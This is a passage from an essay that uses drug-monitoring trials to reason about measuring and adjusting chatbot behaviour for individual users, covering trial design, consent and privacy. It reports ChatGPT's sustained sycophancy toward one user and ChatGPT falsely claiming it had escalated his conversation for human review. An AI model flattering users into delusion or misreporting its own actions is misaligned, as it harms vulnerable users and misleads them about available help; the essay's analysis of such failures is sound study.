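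The sudden drop in lithium level, rather than the low level itself, may explain the difference in relapse. Some patients in the lower group had been at 0.60 or above before the trial. The researchers swapped their 300 mg capsules for identical-looking ones containing 150 mg, which halved the dose overnight. Perlis, Sachs and colleagues (2002) reanalysed the results in *Effect of Abrupt Change From Standard to Low Serum Levels of Lithium*, using each patient's level before and during the trial. Neither level predicted relapse by itself, but the combination did. Patients whose level had dropped relapsed more often than those who stayed in the same range, and patients who had been on a low level all along did about as well as those who had been on a high one.

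This suggests that the sudden fall caused the harm. Alternatively, doctors may have put some patients on a higher level because they needed it, so that any reduction, however slow, would have harmed them. The pattern remained after Perlis and colleagues adjusted for three measures of how ill the patients had been. But they looked for it after the trial had ended, and the groups were small, with only five patients having moved from a low level to a high one.

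Nolen and colleagues also list the abrupt change as a possible source of bias, and note that the clinicians, unlike the patients, knew who had which target. They rated none of the seven trials in their review above 3 on a five-point quality scale.

A trial that compares target levels cannot show whether monitoring works, because no group is treated without the measurements. Gelenberg's team measured lithium in every patient and used the results to reach the assigned target. In a trial of monitoring, one group's doctors would see the blood results and the other group's doctors would go by symptoms and side effects. That would be hard to justify for lithium, because a doctor without blood results could miss a rise towards a toxic level. The evidence on monitoring itself comes from drugs for which omitting the test is less dangerous.

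### On target but no better off

*A multicenter randomized controlled trial on the clinical impact of therapeutic drug monitoring* (Jannuzzi, Bongiovanni and colleagues, 2000) followed 180 people aged 6 to 65 for up to two years. They had newly diagnosed epilepsy and were starting one of five older drugs. In one group, doctors adjusted the dose to bring the blood level into a target range, and in the other they adjusted it according to seizures and side effects.

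Monitoring improved drug levels. In the first months, 8 per cent of monitored patients had an average level outside the target range, compared with 25 per cent of the others. But 60 per cent of monitored patients and 61 per cent of the others achieved a year's remission, and side effects were almost equally common in both groups.

One reason may be that three-quarters of the unmonitored patients were already in range. Monitoring put roughly 17 more patients per hundred in range. Even if being in range raised a patient's chance of remission by 20 percentage points, which would be a large effect, remission in the whole group would rise by only about 3 points, too little for a trial of 180 people to detect. Cochrane's *Therapeutic monitoring of antiepileptic drugs for epilepsy* finds no evidence for routine monitoring but does not rule out a benefit. Few patients in the trial took phenytoin,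 the drug in the Brisbane outbreak. Jannuzzi and colleagues thought measurement was most likely to be useful for that drug.

A later trial in Lausanne tested monitoring of newer epilepsy drugs. In *Therapeutic drug monitoring newer antiepileptic drugs*, Aícua-Rapún, André and colleagues took blood from 151 adults at every visit for a year. One group's doctors got the results within a day, while the other group's got them only if treatment failed. Failure included two or more seizures with loss of awareness, or side effects bad enough to stop the drug. Treatment went the full year without failing in 58 per cent of the first group and 53 per cent of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

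Aícua-Rapún and colleagues think the most likely reason for the trial's result is that the level of these drugs is a poor predictor of their effect. Among patients on lamotrigine, the most common drug in the trial, the median last level was 3.5 mg/L in those whose seizures continued and 2.2 mg/L in the rest. That difference may be due to chance, but if low levels had been causing the failures, the patients whose seizures continued should have had the lower median. Patients whose levels were mostly in range did no better than those whose levels were mostly outside it. These drugs seem to fail the third condition for monitoring, that the level predicts the effect better than the dose does.

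Doctors may also do little with the results, or use them badly. In the Lausanne trial, they changed doses 43 times in the monitored group and 38 times in the other. *Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of the Newer Anti-Epilepsy Medications* notes that doctors often misapplied the measurements in both earlier randomised trials of epilepsy drugs.

The gap between levels and results is wider for antibiotics. *Effect of therapeutic drug monitoring-based dose optimization of piperacillin/tazobactam* (Hagel, Bach and colleagues, 2022) reports the TARGET trial of 254 adults with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All received the antibiotic piperacillin as a continuous infusion. One group got a standard dose of 13.5 grams a day, which doctors lowered only for patients with poor kidney function. For the other group, doctors measured the drug level every day and adjusted the dose, aiming for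 four times the concentration that stops the bacteria from growing. The table compares TARGET with two smaller trials described in *Pharmacodynamic Thresholds for Beta-Lactam Antibiotics*.

| Patients | On target with monitoring | On target without | What happened to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 who were critically ill | 58% | 16% | Not reported |
| 32 with blood cancer and fever | 69% | 19% | No difference in fever or in recovery of white blood cells |
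| 254 with sepsis (TARGET) | 37% | 15% | No difference in organ failure |

In TARGET, 21.6 per cent of monitored patients died within 28 days, compared with 25.8 per cent of the others. The trial was too small to show whether monitoring reduced deaths, since the result is compatible with monitoring halving the risk of death or raising it by almost a third. In 2025, *Higher target attainment for B-lactam antibiotics in patients with Gram-negative bloodstream infections* noted that still no study had convincingly shown that monitoring this family of antibiotics reduces deaths. Two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, did find better cure rates with monitoring.

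An AI provider could make the same mistake as someone who read only the middle columns of the table. If it measured each user's exposure to flattery and made the chatbot less flattering whenever exposure was high, measured exposure would almost certainly fall, but the users might be no better off.

### A trial in which monitoring helped

Infliximab is an antibody given by infusion every few weeks to treat diseases in which the immune system attacks the body, such as rheumatoid arthritis and Crohn's disease. Some patients develop antibodies against it that stop it working. Between 30 and 50 per cent of people who respond to infliximab or similar drugs stop responding within the first few years. Infliximab is a good candidate for monitoring because its level in a patient's blood can fall while the dose stays the same.

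Norwegian researchers tested this in two trials called NOR-DRUM. The first, *Effect of Therapeutic Drug Monitoring vs Standard Therapy During Infliximab Induction (2021)*, enrolled 411 patients starting infliximab. Medicom reports that 100 of the 198 monitored patients in the analysis reached remission (51 per cent), compared with 106 of the 200 on standard therapy (53 per cent).

The second trial, *Effect of Therapeutic Drug Monitoring vs Standard Therapy During Maintenance Infliximab Therapy* (Syversen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2021), enrolled 458 patients who had already been taking infliximab for 30 weeks to three years. The researchers measured the level of the drug and any antibodies against it at every infusion for a year. For the monitored group, software recommended a dose and an interval to keep the level between 3 and 8 mg/L, or recommended stopping the drug if a patient had too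 many antibodies. The other group's doctors used their own judgement and did not see the measurements.

The disease stayed under control for the whole year in 73.6 per cent of monitored patients and 55.9 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the gap was 17.6 percentage points (confidence interval 9.0 to 26.2). Doctors would therefore need to monitor about six patients for a year to prevent one from getting worse. Side effects were about equally common in both groups.

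Before the second trial's results were out, Syversen suggested a reason why the first had found no benefit. As Pullen (2021), in *Therapeutic Drug Monitoring May Offer Little Benefit to Patient Remission Rates*, reports, doctors give high doses at the start, which may have left monitoring with little to improve, and Syversen thought it might work better later in treatment. The second trial fits that suggestion. Most new patients probably have enough of the drug in their blood whether or not anyone checks. Months later the doses are lower and some patients have developed antibodies, so a blood test has more to find. (Pullen adds that monitoring did help the patients in the first trial who developed antibodies.)

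One weakness of the successful trial is that patients and doctors knew who was in the monitored group and could jointly decide that the disease had worsened. If a doctor then raised the infliximab dose for clinical reasons, the trial counted the patient as worse. An increase that the software recommended because of a low drug level apparently did not count, so the same dose increase could be recorded as a failure in the unmonitored group but as routine care in the monitored group.

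Zeraatkar, Pitre and colleagues (2024) combined ten trials with 2,383 patients in *Proactive therapeutic drug monitoring of biologic drugs in patients with inflammatory bowel disease and related conditions*. For long-term infliximab treatment, they estimate that monitoring keeps the disease under control in an extra 146 patients per thousand each year. They are not very certain of this figure, partly because of the lack of blinding. They found little or no effect on quality of life. The effect of monitoring was uncertain for patients starting infliximab and for those on adalimumab, a similar drug.

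For AI, the Norwegian trials suggest that individual readings would help least where a provider has already made nearly every reply safe for everyone. Readings might help more with people who have used a chatbot for months, especially if their exposure has gradually changed in ways that time spent and message counts don't show.

### Combining a reading with what is known about other people

A single blood test can mislead, for example because the patient took the last tablet late. Bayesian dosing reduces this risk by combining the measurement with the average for similar patients. The name refers to a rule for updating an estimate as evidence comes in. In its simplest form:

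estimate = average + w × (reading − average)

w = V ÷ (V + E)

V is the variance between similar patients (the square of the standard deviation), and E is the variance of the measurement error. When patients differ more or the test is more accurate, w is closer to 1 and the reading gets more weight.

Suppose patients like Tom average 0.70 mmol/L on 900 mg of lithium a day, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the blood test has a standard error of 0.10. Tom's test reads 1.00. Then w is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8, and the estimate of his true level is 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.30, or 0.94. To bring him to 0.70, his doctor would prescribe about 670 mg. A doctor who relied only on the reading would prescribe 630 mg, and one who ignored it would leave the dose at 900 mg. If Tom couldn't remember when he took his last tablet, the standard error might be 0.20. Then w would fall to 0.5 and the estimate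 to 0.85, and his doctor would prescribe about 740 mg.

The method is good at reaching targets. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance*, an October 2026 review, cites a study in which the method raised the probability of reaching the piperacillin target from 55 per cent with ordinary monitoring to between 83 and 94 per cent. In another study, of 561 critically ill patients, more than 77 per cent reached the target after one measurement and more than 90 per cent after a second within 24 hours.

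These figures also measure drug levels rather than recovery. According to *Dose individualisation of antibiotics in critically ill patients with inflammation*, neither of the only two large multicentre trials of monitored or Bayesian dosing for such antibiotics showed a benefit on its main outcomes. A later analysis of one trial suggested that some patients benefited, including those whose doctors received a recommendation within 24 hours. It also linked Bayesian dosing to more deaths among patients with the most severe organ failure. The trial was too small to test this properly, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a more precise dose is safer.

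The result also depends on which patients the average comes from. *Improved Vancomycin Target Attainment Following a Quasi-Experimental Change in Pharmacokinetic Model* (Hughes, Tong and Hughes, 2025) compares results before and after hospitals switched the population model in their dosing software for vancomycin, another antibiotic. More patients reached the target after the switch. All three researchers work for the company that makes the software.

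A provider could use the same method for a chatbot. Suppose a typical user gets undue agreement in 10 per cent of conversations about relationships and, given how much users vary, this average should count as much as 20 conversations of evidence. Each user then starts with the equivalent of 2 flagged conversations out of 20. Dana, the invented user whose chatbot keeps agreeing with her suspicions about her sister, has 5 conversations in her first week, and the classifier flags 3 of them.

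| Dana's record | Her own rate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No conversations yet | None | 2 ÷ 20 = 10% |
| 3 flagged out of 5 | 60% | 5 ÷ 25 = 20% |
| 40 flagged out of 90 | 44% | 42 ÷ 110 = 38% |

The provider would not overreact to one bad week, but after three months Dana's own record would outweigh the average.

To do this properly, the provider would need to know how often undue agreement occurs in each kind of conversation and each language, how much users differ, and how often the classifier is wrong. It would have to estimate all of this again for each new version of the model. It would also need to know how much a given change in the chatbot's settings would lower the rate for someone like Dana. Doctors can make the equivalent prediction for lithium because the level rises nearly in proportion to the dose. Even with all these figures, the provider would know only how to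 reach a target, and nobody has established what the target should be.

### The danger of a sudden change

A provider that decides to change someone's chatbot also has to choose how quickly to do it. Perlis and colleagues' reanalysis fits other evidence that stopping lithium suddenly can be harmful. In several studies, patients who stopped lithium relapsed more often than expected of people who had never taken it, although not every study has found this. Perlis and colleagues recommend that doctors reduce lithium over at least two weeks.

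Sudden withdrawal can also distort trials. *Lithium Treatment Over the Lifespan in Bipolar Disorders* cites a review in which 36 per cent of patients on lithium relapsed within a year, compared with 61 per cent of those on placebo. In many early trials, researchers formed the placebo group by abruptly taking patients off lithium. If some of those patients relapsed because of the withdrawal, the trials overstated lithium's benefit. A trial that suddenly took the friendly version of a chatbot away from one group could similarly make that version look healthier for users than it is.

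Some users react to a changed chatbot much as they would to losing a person. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, who analysed 54,861 posts on Reddit forums for ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. They compared posts from the 30 days before and the 30 days after a major update to each. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role play after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor.

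| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing the chatbot that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The mental health row is a count of terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope", and De Freitas cautions that these counts are not clinical assessments. People who post on such forums are probably heavier users than average, and those who dislike an update have more reason to post. The research shows that some users were distressed, but not how many or for how long.

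Negative posts rose less for ChatGPT, whose update OpenAI had advertised in advance, than for Replika. The warning may have helped, but ChatGPT's users may also have been less attached to the product, because ChatGPT is a general assistant and Replika is sold as an intimate companion.

These updates affected everyone, whereas a provider that acted on individual readings would change the chatbot for one person at a time, which could be harder to bear. If Dana's chatbot stopped taking her side overnight, she wouldn't find a forum full of people with the same complaint, and she might conclude that her sister had influenced it. It seems wiser to make the change gradually and explain it.

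However, reducing a behavior slowly could temporarily increase a user's attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of 0.5, so a provider that slowly reduced the strength from 1 to 0 would take the user through that peak. Some changes should also be made immediately. A doctor stops lithium at once if a patient is badly poisoned, and a provider should not take two weeks to phase out replies that confirm a delusion.

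### What a trial with AI users would have to compare

The existing AI studies each cover part of the question, but none compared people whose provider acted on their readings with people whose provider did not. Kirk and colleagues measured people's health and attachment but kept each person's chatbot at one strength for the month, so their trial is more like Gelenberg's comparison of two lithium levels than like NOR-DRUM. Activation capping responds to a reading, but its developers counted harmful replies and did not study users. OpenAI likewise judged its safety summaries by the model's replies.

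A trial could do so by randomly assigning users to three groups.

| Group | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Level-guided | Estimates each user's exposure to undue agreement every week and lowers it in small steps if it is above the target |
| Uniform limits | Lowers undue agreement by the same amount for everyone and sends reminders on a fixed timer |
| Usual service | Changes nothing |

The comparison between the first two groups matters most. If the level-guided group did better than only the third group, its members might have benefited from receiving less flattery overall rather than from having the amount tailored to each person. The provider could rule this out by setting the uniform limit so that the average reduction was the same in the first two groups.

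The study should take readings in all three groups but act on them only in the first, as the researchers did in Norway and Lausanne. It would need to keep the same model for everyone throughout and respond to any sign of a crisis in the usual way, whichever group the user was in.

Many users would have low readings throughout, so monitoring could not help them. EMPiRE, a British trial of epilepsy drugs in pregnancy, avoided this problem. According to *Lamotrigine serum concentrations as longitudinal biomarkers for seizure risk prediction*, doctors took monthly blood samples and randomly assigned only the women whose drug level had fallen by more than a quarter. An AI provider could similarly follow a large number of people who discuss personal matters with a chatbot, and randomly assign only those whose reading rose well above its starting point.

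The trial should last at least six months, because a month of short conversations had no discernible effect on health in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. It would need to measure three things:

- health, through questionnaires and interviews by clinicians who don't know which group a person is in;
- dependence, such as failed attempts to cut down or less time with other people;
- usefulness, for example by asking users a month later whether they still think the chatbot's advice was good.

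The outcomes should not include the classifier's score, because the provider would be adjusting the chatbot to improve that score. Usefulness must be an outcome because a chatbot could avoid agreeing with Dana too readily by refusing to discuss her sister at all.

Testing whether adjustment improves results would require large trials. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, about 25 per cent of people with a relationship-seeking chatbot showed possible signs of dependency, compared with 21 per cent of those with a relationship-avoiding one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 1,730 people in each of three groups, or 5,200 in all, plus extra to allow for dropouts. Detecting a fall in severe crises from 1 in 1,000 people to 1 in 2,000 would take about 47,000 in each group. Few university researchers could recruit that many, but a company with hundreds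 of millions of users could.

A trial with agents could be much shorter, because the damage usually appears sooner. In one group, the agent would ask for approval more often if the user had been approving commands too quickly to have read them. In a second group, it would always ask before deleting live data, and a third group would keep its current settings. After a few weeks, the provider could count the destructive mistakes in each group and the hours users spent answering the agent's questions.

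## Who measures, who acts and who consents

In the drug trials, researchers made sure that blood samples were taken and the results read. Monitoring is less reliable in everyday care. *Standards of lithium monitoring in mental health trusts in the UK* (Collins, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) reports a 2009 audit by 38 of the public bodies that run psychiatric services. Among 2,976 patients who had taken lithium for more than a year, only 30 per cent had received the four tests a year that the national guideline then recommended. Nine per cent had no recorded test, although poor record-keeping may explain some of these gaps.

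That December the National Patient Safety Agency, which collected reports of harm in the health service, issued an alert about lithium. According to Cree's *Why patients on lithium therapy get a safer deal*, the agency had recorded 560 safety incidents involving the drug in five years, and monitoring was one of the main themes. Health organisations had until the end of 2010 to take five actions, which Livewell Southwest's *Lithium policy* (2024) treats as still in force. These include setting up a reliable way to get laboratory results to prescribers and providing a record book in which patients can track their lithium levels. Pharmacists as well as prescribers must check that patients are having regular blood tests.

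Incident reports probably understate monitoring failures, partly because a missed blood test is easier to overlook than the wrong box of medicine. *A mixed methods analysis of lithium-related patient safety incidents in primary care* (Young, Deslandes and colleagues, 2020) examined 138 incidents from England and Wales up to 2013. Ninety-nine were dispensing mistakes, such as the wrong medicine or strength, and only 13 concerned monitoring. Pharmacies, which have a contractual duty to report, accounted for 100 of the 138.

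### No test, a badly timed test, no response

Patients may miss a test because nobody reminds them or their doctor. In the 2009 audit, only one of the 38 organisations had a lithium database that told staff when a test was due. The county of Norfolk had run one for years, covering about 1,300 patients. It sent each patient a reminder every three months and up to two more if needed, the last of which also alerted the family doctor. Cree reports that 95 per cent of these patients had their blood tested twice a year, while 68 per cent of patients in the national audit had at least two tests. Norfolk also reported no lithium incidents in the five years before the alert, when its lead pharmacist would have expected at least 35. Under-reporting may explain some of that difference, but it is harder to explain the higher testing rate that way.

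Prescribers may not know how often they miss tests. Nederlof, Heerdink and colleagues surveyed 117 prescribers in 24 countries for *Monitoring of patients treated with lithium for bipolar disorder* (2018), and 90 per cent said they always monitored their patients. The respondents had volunteered through professional networks, so they were probably more careful than most.

A test can also come at the wrong hour after a dose or the wrong interval after the last test, which wastes effort or misses a change. Parfitt, Duff and colleagues (2021), in *Serum lithium test requesting across three UK regions*, used the same 46,555 requests as Heald and colleagues' study of stability. After a result between 0.40 and 0.99 mmol/L, 69.4 per cent of repeat tests fell outside the expected intervals of about three or six months. More than half of these came before 11 weeks, and only about one in seven came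 after 27 weeks. Some of the early tests will have followed a change of dose or an illness, but Heald and colleagues estimate that their proposal to test stable patients every six months would cut the total number of tests by 15 per cent.

Sometimes nobody acts on a result. The Royal College of Pathologists' *Multidisciplinary work reduces risk* describes a patient with a lithium level of 1.63 mmol/L, in the toxic range, whose family doctor did not follow it up for several months. A pharmacy team noticed it, and there was no evidence that the patient had been harmed. Patients with levels above 1.4 should have daily tests. Parfitt and colleagues found that 60.5 per cent of repeat tests after such a result came within a day, but about 13 per cent came more than a week later. A late test does not prove neglect, since the doctor may have stopped the drug at once. Emergency and other acute units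 requested only 2.4 per cent of all tests but found 38 per cent of levels at or above 1.4, which suggests that many patients were already ill when somebody measured their lithium.

Even doctors who read a result promptly may respond to it differently. Most prescribers in the survey by Nederlof and colleagues aimed for roughly 0.6 to 0.8 mmol/L in long-term treatment. But the lowest upper limit reported was 0.5 and the highest lower limit was 0.8, so a patient at 0.65 could get a lower dose from one prescriber and a higher dose from another.

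### A million words with ChatGPT

In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian businessman with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. The exchange ran to more than a million words over about 300 hours in roughly a month. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, most recently as a safety researcher, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission and published an analysis that October.

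Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that OpenAI's own safety classifiers repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. OpenAI had developed these classifiers in research with MIT and published them for anyone to use. According to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, they flagged more than 85 per cent of the messages for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90 per cent for affirming his "uniqueness".

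Adler ran the classifiers afterwards, from outside OpenAI. His results show that the company had a tool that could have flagged this conversation, but not whether it was running that tool on live conversations. Landymore notes that OpenAI had not said that it was. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". That could mean that OpenAI never ran the classifiers on the conversation, or that it ran them and nobody acted on the results. These failures would need different remedies, since the first would be like the patients who had no blood test and the second like the patient whose reading was 1.63.

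Phang and colleagues also caution that their classifiers may misjudge individual conversations and are better suited to describing patterns across many. Occasional mistakes could hardly produce a rate of 85 per cent, but a classifier that routinely labels too many messages as agreement could. Ruling this out would require running the same classifiers on ordinary conversations of similar length. If they flagged unwavering agreement in 70 per cent of messages about holiday plans, for example, Brooks's figure would be much weaker evidence that his conversations were unusual.

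The case also doesn't show that a classifier would have worked better than measuring usage time. Brooks's three hundred hours in a month come to about ten hours a day, so OpenAI could have singled him out by usage time alone. A classifier would be more useful for someone like Dana, the invented user who talks to her chatbot for an hour each evening and gets the same flattery.

OpenAI's clearest failure to act came after a user reported harm directly. Brooks wrote to its support team about a "severe psychological impact" and offered his transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He wrote back that this was a serious report of psychological harm, and received a general message about AI models making mistakes. A third attempt, with files of excerpts, was no more successful. Adler accepts that support staff receive an enormous number of questions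 and that many are not equipped to deal with people in crisis, but OpenAI did not need a classifier to detect this harm.

ChatGPT made matters worse by claiming that it had sent the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to do this. Such false assurances are dangerous because a person who believes help is coming may stop asking for it. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved the model's responses to people in distress.

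### One company in several roles

Several organisations share the work of lithium treatment, whereas a chatbot provider may do nearly all of it.

| Task | Lithium | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Make the product | Manufacturer | Provider |
| Decide the dose | Doctor | Provider sets the behaviour, user decides how long to talk |
| Take the reading | Laboratory | Provider |
| Set the target range | Outside specialists | Provider |
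| See the result | Doctor and patient | Provider |
| Profit from continued use | Manufacturer | Provider |

A laboratory earns nothing extra by reporting that a patient's level is normal, but an AI provider that finds its model flatters users too much may have to make its product less appealing. The provider wants both light and heavy users to renew their subscriptions, though it does not always want them to spend more time with the product, because heavy users cost more to serve.

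According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's research with MIT on heavy users led its safety researchers to suggest that ChatGPT prompt people in very long sessions to take a break. The researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. The idea made no progress for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. The doubts about the evidence were reasonable, but a break reminder is easy to add and withdraw, so OpenAI could have tried it on weaker evidence than a drug would need.

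The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service warns that drug monitoring is more likely to fail when one organisation takes the sample and another has to review the result. Other risks it lists are staff not knowing that a result has arrived and unclear responsibility for acting on it. A provider that fills every role itself could in principle change a chatbot's behaviour seconds after a worrying reading, but Brooks's emails suggest that handovers can fail inside one company too.

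A provider could give up some control without losing speed if it kept taking the readings and acting on them while an outside body set the target range and checked a sample. At present, providers decide what to disclose. Georgetown Law points out that OpenAI did not describe in detail how it arrived at its October 2025 estimates of users in crisis, or commit to updating them regularly. Adler, quoted in Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis*, says companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. His own study is a small example of independent checking, in which a user supplies the transcripts and someone outside the company runs a published test.

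Under the 2009 alert, a pharmacist who finds no recent blood test has reason to question dispensing more tablets, even if the doctor has signed the prescription. AI has no obvious counterpart to this check. For a chatbot, it would require someone outside the product team who could delay an update or tighten a setting until the monitoring results were available.

### Agreeing to be measured

A patient who has a lithium blood test knows about the test and roughly what it is for. The laboratory checks for lithium and a few related things, such as signs of kidney trouble. An AI provider that reads conversations for signs of dependence or delusion may also learn about a user's marriage, debts and religious doubts, and the user may never know about the monitoring.

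Consent in medicine is often less informed than it sounds. In the 2009 audit, only 45 per cent of patients who had recently started lithium had a record of being told the signs of poisoning. But patients seem willing to accept monitoring that they can see and that helps them, since few in Norfolk chose to stay off the register. A provider could follow that example by asking users separately for permission to keep a running estimate, instead of relying on a line in the terms of service. It could also show them the estimate and explain what it would change.

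People also need to be able to refuse monitoring. A doctor may decline to prescribe lithium to someone who will not have blood tests, because the drug is too dangerous without them. Most chatbot use is not that dangerous, so a provider could offer those who refuse a version with stricter fixed limits. But someone with paranoid beliefs might be especially likely to refuse, and being asked could frighten them. If a user threatens another person, the decision to monitor cannot depend only on the user's consent.

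Notes about a user's mental state raise harder questions than a short-lived measurement because they can affect how the chatbot treats that user later. OpenAI does not specify how long it keeps its safety summaries. A lithium result goes out of date within months, and the next test replaces it. But nothing replaces a note that someone was suicidal in March if the person feels better and never mentions it again. Keeping the note for a year might mean treating a healthy person as fragile, while deleting it after a week might lose the connection between two warning signs. Different notes could reasonably expire at different times, with a review before any extension.

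Mistakes are also harder to correct than in drug monitoring. Suppose Dana asks a chatbot for help with a short story, told in the first person, about a woman planning to kill herself. The chatbot makes a note of this, and when she asks two weeks later about the maximum dose of her father's painkillers, it gives her a crisis line number instead of an answer. Dana has no document to prove that she was writing fiction, whereas a doctor who doubts a lithium result can repeat the test the next morning, and an adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can prove their age.

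She could at least see the note, add an explanation and ask a person to review it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to health data and generally lets people see and correct what a company holds about them. But a person in crisis might be distressed by reading a blunt description of it, and someone planning violence might learn what to leave out. A provider could delay access in those few cases and allow it in the rest.

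Appeals need to go to staff who can understand them, so a form that leads to the same support queue would not be enough, given what happened to Brooks's emails.

### People who stop talking

People who confide in a chatbot because it will not judge them may say less if they learn that it records their state of mind. They may also stop using it and lose the only help they were willing to seek. Those with the most to lose from a record, such as a pilot with depression or a parent in a custody dispute, may be the first to stop confiding.

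Their silence would also distort the readings. In the earlier example of a million users, a classifier found 1,350 of the 1,500 who had suicidal plans. If a third of the 1,500 stopped mentioning their plans after hearing about the notes, it would find only 900. The provider's figures would show a third fewer suicidal users, although nobody was safer. A clinic can see which patients have missed a blood test, but the provider can't tell a user who has become guarded from one who has recovered.

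A provider could reduce this problem by promising not to share notes with employers, insurers or advertisers, and by keeping its response mild unless the danger is immediate. It could also survey users anonymously about what they no longer tell the chatbot. But a promise from the company that profits from the conversations may not reassure people, which is another reason to give some of the work to someone else.

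### What a provider can learn without individual records

A provider can make many decisions about a chatbot without keeping records on individual users. If an update raised the rate of undue agreement from 1 to 2 per cent of conversations, the provider would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change from random samples of about 2,300 conversations from before the update and 2,300 from after it, assuming that its classifier identified undue agreement accurately. The provider could remove names and account numbers from the samples first. It would not need to know whose conversations they were, because the remedy would be to retrain the model or withdraw the update for everybody.

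Anthropic has similarly studied Claude with a method that groups conversations without researchers reading them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unexpected misbehaviour from users' responses to it. This approach might detect faults that nobody thought to test for, like the sycophancy of April 2025. It should work best where users complain, but Brooks did not complain for most of the month because he believed what ChatGPT told him.

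A provider cannot learn from population figures that one particular man has been awake all night planning to save the world. To help him, it has to measure his conversation, but it does not necessarily have to keep the measurement. A program could count signs of undue agreement during a conversation, adjust the replies if the count got too high, and delete the count at the end. Since the classifiers flagged more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, almost any long stretch of that conversation would have triggered an adjustment.

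That would not help someone whose exposure builds up over many short conversations. Dana's provider would need to keep a record from one evening to the next, but the record could be a single number instead of a description, and it could be stored on her phone. Lithium patients similarly carry their own results in a record book so that the information goes with them.

### Models on a user's own machine

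Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If Dana runs such a model on her own computer, its developer never sees her conversations. This removes most of the privacy problem, but also most of the developer's means of helping her. The developer cannot keep a safety summary, move her to a stricter version or recall a faulty copy. It can only make the model safer for all users before release and hope that users replace old versions with better ones.

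Many people use open-weight models through an app or website rather than running them at home. The operator of that service controls the settings and can monitor conversations, as OpenAI does. The duty to act would then fall more naturally on the operator than on the developer, just as the doctor who prescribes lithium is responsible for follow-up.

A model running on a home computer is technically easier to measure than a closed model, because the user has access to its activations. Dana could install a program that measured and reduced the model's flattery, and no company would need to know. People with diabetes do something similar when they measure their own blood sugar and adjust their insulin.

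A person with diabetes usually still wants to be well when their glucose reading is high, but someone who has come to believe that only a chatbot understands them may see a flattery monitor as an obstacle and delete it. A user could prepare for this while well, perhaps by choosing limits that take a day to lift or by giving a friend the password. A skilled user could get around these safeguards, but even a day's delay might help someone in a manic episode. If a user installs no monitor, only the people around them are in a position to notice a problem.
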